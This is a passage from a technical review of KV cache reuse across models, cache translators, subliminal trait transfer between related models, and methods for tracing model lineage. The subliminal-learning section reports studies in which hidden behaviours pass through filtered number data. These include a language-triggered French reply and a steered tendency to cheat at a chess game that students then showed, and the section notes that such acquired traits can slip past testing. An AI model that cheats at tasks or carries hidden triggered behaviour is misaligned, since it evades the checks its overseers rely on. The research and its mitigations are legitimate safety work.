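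*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) studies updates within one product line. A company that updates its model would like the new version to use caches that the old one stored. The researchers gave each new version a list of made-up keys and values and asked for the value of one key. The list had 32 entries in the shortest prompts and about 2,000 in the longest, with 192 questions for each length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Of the questions that the new version answered correctly with its own cache, the last column shows how many it got wrong with the old version's cache.

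| Update | 512 tokens, own cache | 512 tokens, old cache | 32,000 tokens, own cache | 32,000 tokens, old cache | Correct answers lost at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 78% |

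In this test, the GLM update and the newer DeepSeek update could each be mistaken for the version before it. The Qwen update loses accuracy at every length, even after a correction for position encoding. The average score can mislead, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At 32,000 tokens, the old cache raised the new version's overall score because the older version was much better at this task (55.7 per cent against 25.5). But the new version still lost 13 of its 49 correct answers while gaining 24 others.

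Tao and colleagues suggest that models with stronger retrieval preserve correct answers more reliably. The table is consistent with this, but the models with stronger retrieval also differ from the others in size and developer, and probably in how much they were retrained. Zhipu and DeepSeek describe the GLM-5.3 and Flash-0731 updates as further post-training of the same model. If Alibaba retrained Qwen more heavily, that could explain the loss just as well.

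Results were milder on ordinary questions. On three sets of long documents, Flash-0731 produced its first token 2.1 to 5.1 times sooner with the old cache. F1 held steady on one set and fell by 3 and 7 points on the other two. Some of the loss came only from differences in wording. Asked which of two bands was still together, the model answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together" with the old one, which cut that answer's F1 from 1.00 to 0.40. Other answers were wrong, such as one that named the wrong city for the death of a man's father.

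A cache also reflects how the sender processed the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has had no instruction training, scored 0 on the lookup task because it usually repeated the question. Given the Flash version's cache of the same 2,000-token prompt, it scored 91 per cent with no change to its weights. A receiver may therefore adopt another developer's way of answering along with the document.

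If an update had mostly rotated the parent's coordinates, a simple linear correction should repair much of the damage. Tao and colleagues fitted one on 500 documents for both DeepSeek updates. For V4-Flash, it raised accuracy from 31 to 40 per cent at 32,000 tokens but lowered it from 65 to 59 per cent at 16,000. For V4.1-Flash, it lowered accuracy from 72 to 53 per cent at 256,000 tokens. They fitted the correction on passages of only 1,024 tokens, which put it at a disadvantage with long prompts. Even so, the original coordinates usually worked as well as the fitted ones.

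The error builds up from layer to layer. At layer 37 of Flash-0731, swapping in the old version's cache for that layer alone changed the attention output by 0.019, where 0 means no change. Feeding in the hidden state that earlier layers had produced from old caches changed it by 0.473. In four cases where the old cache had caused a wrong answer, restoring the proper caches for layers 36 to 42 corrected only one. Recomputing the last few layers is therefore unlikely to repair an exchange if the error arose earlier.

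### A linear translator between two Pythia sizes

If two models have different shapes, the simplest translator is one matrix that converts the sender's hidden states to the receiver's width. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which have the same tokenizer. They translated hidden states from layer 8 of the smaller model and inserted them at layer 16 of the larger one, both two thirds of the way up.

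The task was to answer questions that require combining several facts from a passage. The final evaluation had 396 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase. In the text baseline, the smaller model wrote a message about the passage and the larger one answered from that message.

| What the larger model worked with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, nothing inserted | 8.8% |
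| A text message from the smaller model | 8.3% |
| The prompt, plus the translated state at 1% strength | 9.3% |
| The prompt, with 30% of its state replaced | 4.9% |
| The prompt, with its state fully replaced | 0.3% |
| Full replacement, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Full replacement, rescaled, from another question | 0.6% |

The translated states had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own, but replacing the receiver's state with the translated one cut the number of correct answers from 35 to about one. Adding a little of the translated state instead gave a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped.

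As with the cosines for fine-tuned models, the 0.97 may mostly reflect what all the hidden states have in common. The last two rows are consistent with that, since the right question's state did hardly better than another question's. Zhang and Xin take the failure of the shuffled states as evidence that the translated state holds information about its own question, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak support.

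The experiment provides little evidence about whether the two models could communicate by some better method. The receiver got fewer than one answer in ten right even with the full prompt, and a text message didn't help either, so a successful exchange would have been hard to detect. The result does show that a close match between states, measured outside the model, doesn't guarantee that the receiver can compute with them.

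### Blending two sizes without training

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B have caches of the same shape, as do Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used this for CacheFuse, a method with no translator and no training. Both models read the same prompt, and the software mixes their caches with one number $\theta$ for all layers:

$$(K, V)_{\text{fused}} = \theta\,(K, V)_{\text{sender}} + (1-\theta)\,(K, V)_{\text{receiver}}$$

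The receiver works alone at $\theta = 0$ and uses only the sender's cache at $\theta = 1$. Khare tested both directions for each pair on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Sender to receiver | Receiver alone | Best blend | Sender's cache only | Sender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
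| 8B to 4B | 87.0 | 91.7 | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| 4B to 8B | 91.2 | 91.7 | 39.2 | 87.0 |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | 52.7 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 73.9 |
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 73.9 | 74.7 | 23.7 | 52.7 |

The largest gain was on OpenBookQA, where blending in the 8B model's cache raised Qwen3-4B's score by 8.6 points, from 78.0 to 86.6 per cent. Khare chose the best $\theta$ for this figure using the test questions. The $\theta$ that did best on 1,000 training questions gives 84.4 per cent, a gain of 6.4 points.

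The practical benefit is doubtful. By the time the blend is ready, the 8B model has read the whole question and could answer it. Alone, the 8B model scored 85.0 per cent on OpenBookQA and produced its first token in 79 milliseconds, compared with 119 for the blend. The time to a complete answer was about the same. CacheFuse is much faster than having one model write the other a hint, but using the 8B model alone also takes less computation than writing a hint.

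The column for the sender's cache alone matters most for the question of ancestry. In three of the four directions, another model's cache was close to useless, as one would expect for models from separate pretraining runs. But Qwen3-4B lost only 3.6 points on ARC-Challenge when it worked entirely from the 8B model's cache. It lost about 7 points on two other test sets and 13 on the hardest one.

This is hard to explain if the two models have nothing in common. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which training could arrange in 40,320 orders, so two separate runs are very unlikely to agree on the order in even one layer. A shared recipe and shared data can't fully explain it, because Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B presumably had those too and their exchange failed. Alibaba may have started one model from a cut-down version of the other, or both from a common source, much as Meta did with Llama 3.2.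 Khare's experiments don't test this, and an undisclosed ancestor wouldn't by itself explain why the exchange works so much better in one direction. Until somebody compares the weights, the pair remains an unexplained exception and doesn't prove that shared ancestry is unnecessary.

Khare also didn't run the LatentMAS audits' test of swapping in a cache from a different question, so part of the gain may not depend on what the sender's cache contains.

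### Trained translators between unrelated models

Trained translators more strongly challenge the idea that compatibility requires shared ancestry, because they work between families. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a network that merges the caches of two models and gives the result to the receiver, without changing either model's weights. The experiments paired Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and combined models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. As in CacheFuse, both models read the input.

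*KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that converts the sender's cache of a passage into one for the receiver. For each token, a selector chooses which of several small networks to use. The group tested the translator on transfers among Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B. On three sets of questions with fixed answer options, receivers averaged 95 per cent of the accuracy they had when they read the passage themselves. From Llama to Gemma, accuracy was 43.3 per cent with the translated cache and 43.4 per cent with Gemma's own.

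On questions whose answers are phrases from the passage, the average F1 was 121 per cent of the receiver's normal score. Translation alone can't raise the score above 100 per cent, so the translator must be doing something else as well. F1 also rose from 0.44 to 0.53 when Llama's own cache went through a translator back into Llama. The translator probably learned something about the expected form of the answers during training, which may also have raised the 95 per cent figure.

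*Latent Cache Flow* (2026) reports that training a translator for one sender-receiver pair takes four to five hours on a single A100. The translator has about 6 million parameters, compared with 478 million for Cache-to-Cache's. The smaller size saves memory but little time, since most of the training time goes into running the two models. At this rate, training translators for all 90 sender-receiver pairs among ten models would take 360 to 450 hours, and every new version adds more. *Latent Cache Flow* also needs the weights of both models in each pair.

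A shared intermediate format would avoid the need for a separate translator in each direction between every pair of models. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) gives each model two adapters, one to write its cache into a common space and one to read from it, so ten models need 20 adapters instead of 90 translators. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this approach reached only 36 per cent accuracy from Llama to Qwen, compared with 72 per cent for Qwen alone. But it also scored 0 from Llama to Llama, which suggests a problem with their implementation more than with the idea. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) extends trained cache exchange to models with different tokenizers.

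Related models can also need trained components between them, and these components are sensitive to the exact weights. KVPacket, one of the methods in Shi, Zheng and Lou's benchmark, wraps a few trained tokens around each cached document to help the receiver read it. When a close relative of the receiver wrote the caches instead of the receiver itself, F1 dropped significantly in 12 of 18 tests, by up to 0.146. Retraining the tokens for the new sender recovered the loss and took about 20 GPU-hours per sender with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. Tokens trained for a different relative recovered only part of the loss. Software that only corrected the positions, with no trained parts, lost at most 0.035 in the same tests, though its scores were lower to begin with.

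## Traits that pass between related models through training data

A model can influence a related model through the text it generates, without any transfer of internal state. Many developers fine-tune on text that another model wrote, and if both models descend from the same weights, that text can pass on traits even when it contains no mention of them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The effect is relevant to shared formats because its most likely explanations depend on the internal coordinates that related models have in common.

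### Owls and number sequences

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the original experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student.

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, the teacher wrote 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.
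3. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. This student never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings and count how often it names the owl.

A student model trained through a very small adapter (rank 1) on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats named the cat 87 per cent of the time. A student fully fine-tuned on the same lists did so 3 per cent of the time.

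Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that they had fine-tuned to have a preference, instead of giving them one in a system prompt, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is closer to the case of two models derived from the same base. A shared base seemed essential at first, because a love of owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls*.

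### The argument from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues supported their finding with a proof, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. It uses the same approximation for small weight changes that explained why a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's coordinates. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's by $d$. On the unrelated prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ now holds the derivatives of the outputs. If the student takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

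$$\delta \propto J^\top J\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \delta \propto \lVert J d \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If that change affects the outputs at all, the step moves the student partly towards it.

Suppose a model has two weights, the second of which controls its fondness for cats. Its number-writing output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. A teacher made by raising both weights by 0.1 therefore has an output 0.3 higher. Training a student copy of the original model to close this gap changes its weights in proportion to (0.3, 0.6), so its fondness for cats increases even though it was trained only to imitate numbers. In a separately trained student, the output might instead fall by 2 for each unit of the second weight. Training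 it to close the same gap would then change its weights in proportion to (0.3, −0.6), and its fondness for cats would decrease.

An experiment on handwritten digits isolates the effect. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to recognise digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student can then recognise digits, although its training included no images of them.

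Zhang and Chen stress that the proof covers only the first step, near the shared start. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait is passed on. If the number-writing output didn't depend on the second weight, the student would still move towards the teacher, but not in the weight that matters for cats. They tested this with networks that recognise both digits and clothing. They retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student from the same checkpoint to match only the teacher's digit outputs. In a very narrow network, the student confused the two 41 per cent as often as the teacher did. In two convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a separate test, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved far from the common start.

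### How an animal gets into a list of numbers

The proof doesn't explain what the numbers contain. Blank and colleagues hold that a system prompt such as "You love cats." works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they dropped the system prompt and added only the vector, the students still acquired the preference. The vector has meaningful effects, such as talk about cats, as well as effects that are quirks of one set of weights, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce the quirks only by learning the vector, so it learns the meaningful effects too.

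Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is accidental. With a meaningful link, for example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the transferred preference grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. The result fits the idea that copies share accidental connections that other models lack, though it doesn't rule out meaningful links.

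Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the students. They found a clear steering vector only in students whose teacher had been steered with one, not in students of prompted teachers. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector taken from the model's reaction to a request to talk about the animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself.

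Blank and colleagues' theory also predicts which traits will pass. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the model's preferences, and students didn't acquire those preferences. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by using a rank-1 adapter and a suitable learning rate. Failure to steer a model toward a trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait can't pass.

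### Varying the ancestry one property at a time

Models built on one checkpoint share its random starting weights, its training text and the order of that text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these factors using small models, mostly versions of Pythia-160M, that had been pretrained repeatedly with one property changed. For the pairs with different starting weights but the same text order, they retrained two models themselves, because the published versions with that label turned out to have the same starting weights.

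They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, collected its number lists and trained students on them under many settings. Each student had a control trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows how many students gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did. For those students only, it also shows the median and largest gains over the matching control, in percentage points.

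| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
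| OLMo: training text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 6 per cent of students above every control, so some transfer happened in every row. Subliminal learning doesn't require shared ancestry, but shared ancestry makes it far stronger. In Pythia, the median gain falls from 35.3 points when teacher and student are the same model to 0.8 when they share only their architecture and training text. Even the low medians in the lower rows overstate the typical gain, because they exclude the roughly four fifths of students that didn't beat every control.

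The same-model rows are the relevant ones for fine-tuned relatives, because developers share trained weights, not just the random initialization. In Pythia, sharing an initialization still has a visible effect after separate pretraining. In OLMo it doesn't, and sharing the training text helps more. However, the two sets aren't quite comparable, because all the Pythia-160M versions were trained on the same text, though not always in the same order.

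One experiment suggests how a trait could cross between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then replaced its lists with random draws that had the same frequencies. Students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A signal as crude as a surplus of certain numbers may well affect a separately trained model too, if that model learned similar associations from the same text. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers across replies destroyed most of the effect, so results from small Pythia models may exaggerate how much crosses this way.

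The results look different if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which is common when the teacher's weights are available. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Among the small Pythia models, pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. But a teacher that prefers cats gives "cat" a slightly higher probability even in a text that never mentions cats, and the student can learn from this. One variant used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names from the comparison. Transfer between copies of one model then dropped sharply but did not vanish, while almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Transfer without any visible trace of the animal again seems to depend on shared ancestry.

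Checkpoints from the same pretraining run can also differ greatly in how well they pass on traits as teachers and acquire them as students. Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps passed its preferences on to later checkpoints but acquired few itself. Across 13 checkpoints of a run, the strength of transfer was very nearly the product of a teacher score and a student score, with a small correction for how close the two checkpoints were. Transfer between closely related models can therefore be weak if either the teacher or the student is a poor one.

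### A skill that reached Qwen but not Nemotron

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether related models can pass on a skill as well as a preference. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was correct 27.3 per cent of the time when counting how often a letter occurs in a string of 11 to 13 words. A copy fine-tuned for the task, which served as the teacher, was correct 97.6 per cent of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed every example containing words related to counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers scored 44.1 per cent, while a control student trained on answers from the unmodified model scored 26.6 per cent. When both teacher and student used adapters only on their attention layers, the student scored 59.8 per cent.

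NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B did not get better at counting letters when trained on the same kind of text. It scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control and 9.8 before training. Direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9 per cent, so the model can learn to count letters.

This result does not necessarily contradict the Pythia results, because the Nemotron test could hardly have detected the 0.8-point gain typical of unrelated Pythia models. The correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer scores 9.1 per cent, and Nemotron was in effect guessing both before and after training. With 3,300 questions, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two such scores by 0.7 points. Tang and colleagues detected the Pythia gains by running thousands of students, and their strongest results across Pythia models often came after training so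 long that it damaged the students' general language ability.

The task is probably part of the reason too. A preference needs only a small change in the probability of one word, while counting needs a procedure that gives the right number. Nemotron's poor starting point can't be the whole explanation. When Feng and colleagues repeated the counting experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that model also started at about the level of guessing (10 per cent), but students of the same model still did better than their controls.

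Size alone does not explain the difference either. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. So a little does pass between unrelated models of ordinary size, at least for a simple preference. Nobody has shown whether any skill would pass with more data or another training method.

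Much stranger traits can pass between copies of one model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to reply in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained on its probabilities on number lists replied in French to 23.5 per cent of such questions and to none of the others. In another test, they steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Its students, also trained only on numbers and probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

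### Training on another descendant's text

A company might fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on customer-service replies written by another firm's derivative of that checkpoint. This is close to the same-model condition, since the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting checkpoint. The replies could pass on traits that the other firm gave its model deliberately or never noticed.

It's less clear what happens if the company starts from its own earlier derivative, because then both models have moved away from the ancestor. None of these experiments trained one developer's derivative on another's text. The nearest evidence comes from two models in the same family, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think. Blank and colleagues extracted a vector for each trait from both models and found that it helped predict text the other had written under the influence of that trait, both number lists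 and ordinary text. Across families, a vector from OLMo-3 made Qwen2.5's number lists harder to predict. This suggests that sibling models can pass traits to each other, but the test didn't show that training on a sibling's text changes a model.

How the company trains its model matters about as much as whose text it uses. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to adapters, but Feng and colleagues also found it under full fine-tuning once the student had 500,000 different lists. With 10,000 lists, only students with the smallest adapters acquired the preference. For larger adapters, up to 40 passes over those 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different lists. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values strengthened the effect, although one might expect them to weaken it.

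These figures are near the worst case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the trait transferred most strongly. A developer would more likely choose the rate that gives the best predictions on unseen examples. At that rate, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs mostly did not.

Filtering the data helps with only part of the problem. In a related experiment, a teacher that preferred Catholicism answered ordinary instructions. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence" that the original filter had let through. Students trained on a newly generated set with a stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often as those trained on the original set. Words related to the trait can influence any student trained on the text, whether or not it is related to the teacher. Lists of numbers contain no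 such words, so a filter has nothing to remove.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had more success by changing how the student trains. Their method limits how far the student's output probabilities drift, and works best early in training. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced the unwanted trait substantially while the student kept most of what it was supposed to learn. The method worked better than paraphrasing the data or freezing some of the layers. Feng and colleagues got the opposite result, and it isn't clear why. Their penalties in the number experiments limited the weights, but in a related experiment, where the student learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a stronger penalty on the drift of its output probabilities also made the trait pass more strongly.

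A company that tests its finished model can easily miss an acquired trait, because the effect weakens or vanishes if the system prompt differs from the one used in training. Direct questions can also mislead. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", yet they mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Someone who has the weights can look for traits there instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the student's adapter, using word directions computed from the base model, without access to the training data.

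Dubiński and colleagues don't claim that this already affects commercial models, whose training data are larger and more varied than theirs. The small effect on the Llama student suggests that developers can still lower the risk by using text from a model of another lineage. But developers then have to know the teacher's base model, which its maker may not have disclosed.

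## Finding out which systems share an ancestor

A developer who wants to avoid a related model's text or use its cache first has to know which models are related. How reliably anyone can find out depends on what they can see. Some models' documentation names a parent. If the weights are public, an investigator can compare two models number by number. Many commercial services give customers only the probabilities of individual tokens, or only the text of the answers.

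### What uploaders declare

Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 568,496, or 29.6 per cent, have a base_model tag, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, also found that fewer than 30 per cent of models name a parent. Models trained from scratch have no parent to name, and neither count separates them from derivatives whose uploaders left the field empty.

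A model card, the descriptive text on a model's page, can still identify the model's parent if the uploader mentions it there. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04 per cent of the models in their 2025 census, so about a third have none. The median card is only about 240 words long. Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a card higher, at over 50 per cent in one passage and over 60 per cent in another. The census figure is probably more reliable because the researchers requested each model's card individually.

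Missing records matter less for the models that people use most. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which account for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Because Hugging Face's metadata often omits derivations and other details, they paid trained annotators to record them by hand for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

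Wrong tags are harder to count than missing ones because someone must first establish the true parent. They can arise without bad intent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, mention simple mistakes and third parties who re-upload someone else's model. An annotator who relies on the documentation will copy such an error, so checking a declared parent requires evidence from the model itself.

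### Comparing the weights

If an investigator has both models' weights and the models have the same shape, the simplest test is to subtract one set of weights from the other and measure the length of the difference. As in the two-neuron example, this length is small for a fine-tuned copy and large for a separately trained twin.

Distances can also reveal a whole family tree. Suppose that every round of fine-tuning moves the weights roughly at right angles to every other round, which is plausible for separate tasks in a space with billions of dimensions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between models $a$ and $b$ is then the sum of the squared lengths of all the fine-tuning steps on the path that connects them:

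$$\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert^2 \approx \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{path}(a,b)} \lVert d_i \rVert^2$$

A direct link between a grandparent and a grandchild, or between two siblings, is therefore longer than either of the parent-child links it would replace. A program that connects all the models with the shortest total length of links will pick out the real parent-child links. Ogawa and colleagues used weight distances to recover every link in 25 small trees that they had built themselves.

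The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which one is the parent. MoTHer, a method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, uses the kurtosis of the weights to identify the parent. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute to the weights' spread. Laufer and colleagues cite another clue, that models with larger weights overall tend to be higher in a family tree.

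Reconstruction becomes less reliable if a model is missing. Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model heavily, a step of length 3, and keeps the result private. It then publishes two light variations of the private model, each a step of length 1 from it. Each variation is $\sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.2$ from the base and $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$ from the other variation. The program will link the two variations, so one will look like the other's child. Someone who only wants to exchange caches can tolerate this error because the two models are still close relatives, but someone enforcing a licence may not be able to. Merged models are a separate problem because they have several parents and so don't fit into a tree.

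Investigators can also compare what two models have learned instead of their raw weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a score based on "knowledge vectors" that falls with each round of fine-tuning. In two small image classifiers, the score stayed above 0.2 for MobileNet-V2 and 0.3 for ResNet-18, which was still high enough to distinguish descendants from unrelated models. The number of rounds affected the score more than whether the new data came from a different field. Large language models may well keep more of their original representations than these classifiers do, but these scores are not evidence of that.

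The distance between two models' weights is a better guide to whether they share a format than the angles between their steering vectors. The distance is small only if the weights match position by position. Unrelated models partly agree on the angles, so a high score based on angles could reflect similar training data.

### Following the training history through probabilities

Some services and most software for running open models can return the probability that a model gives each token. Ogawa and colleagues designed their method for investigators who can see these probabilities but not the weights. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model gives to its training examples, and that the model's descendants keep some of this increase.

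The investigator needs a set of examples for every task that any model in the tree might have learned. For task $\tau$, the method compares a model $m$ with a possible parent $f$:

$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \frac{1}{|P_\tau|} \sum_{(x,y) \in P_\tau} \big( S_m(x,y) - S_f(x,y) \big)$$

Here $P_\tau$ is the set of examples, 100 per task in the experiments, and $S_m(x,y)$ is the average log-probability per token that model $m$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. If $f$ really is the parent, $m$ has had exactly one more round of training, so $\delta$ should be clearly positive for one task and close to zero for the rest. The score for a possible parent rewards this pattern:

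$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest values and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest.

Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths, then makes two copies of the maths model and trains one on translation and the other on writing text from data. The candidates for the translation model's parent score as follows (the figures are invented).

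| Possible parent | Maths | Translation | Data to text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model (true parent) | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Base model | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Data-to-text model (sibling) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

In the version Ogawa and colleagues call TRACE-Edge, the program computes this score for every ordered pair of models and chooses the tree with the highest total. This method can choose the wrong parent. In the example, if training on maths had raised the first figure by 1.5 instead of 0.6, the base model would have scored 1.1 and beaten the true parent. They note that the increase was far larger for their maths task than for other tasks, which may explain some of their errors.

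Their second version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model has improved over the base by more than a set threshold. It then looks for a parent whose list has exactly one fewer task. The table shows the share of models that each method matched to the right parent, averaged over the 25 trees. Each tree had seven or nine models and started from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B or a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

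| Method | Tested with the training examples | Tested with similar, unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Tree from agreement between outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Calling every model a child of the base | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Without the training examples, the method is little better than one that only compares outputs, and results vary widely between trees. For the Llama-3.1-8B trees, TRACE-Edge found 23 per cent of parents, fewer than the 33 per cent that an investigator would find by always naming the base model as the parent. The inherited part of the signal weakens first. Of 24 measurements for tasks that a model's ancestors had learned, 22 showed the expected increase with the training examples, but only 11 did with unseen examples.

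The method also assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree. It always returns a complete tree, so if the true parent is a private model, it assigns another model as the parent without indicating that the true one is missing. The investigator must know the base model and have a complete list of the tasks. When Ogawa and colleagues estimated the base instead, they identified it in 22 of the 25 trees when they used the training examples and in 15 when they did not.

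Few outsiders who investigate a commercial model will meet these conditions. A company that pays a contractor for fine-tuning comes much closer to meeting them, because it has the training data and may have received every version. It could use the method to check whether each new version was fine-tuned from the agreed model.

### Counting identical next tokens

An investigator who can see only a model's answers has to work from its behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, consider a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have pretrained its own. Their test works like this:

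1. The investigator draws several thousand short random prompts and avoids those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. The investigator sends each prompt to the suspect, to the possible parent and to a set of control models that are not its ancestors, and records only the first token of each reply.
3. For the suspect and the possible parent, the investigator calculates the share $\mu$ of prompts on which both gave the same token. The same calculation for each control model gives $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and so on.
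4. For each control model, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with that control, so $\mu \leq \mu_i$. A statistical test gives the probability of a gap as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.
5. The investigator concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if the test rejects every one of these null hypotheses. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from random sampling at 5 per cent.

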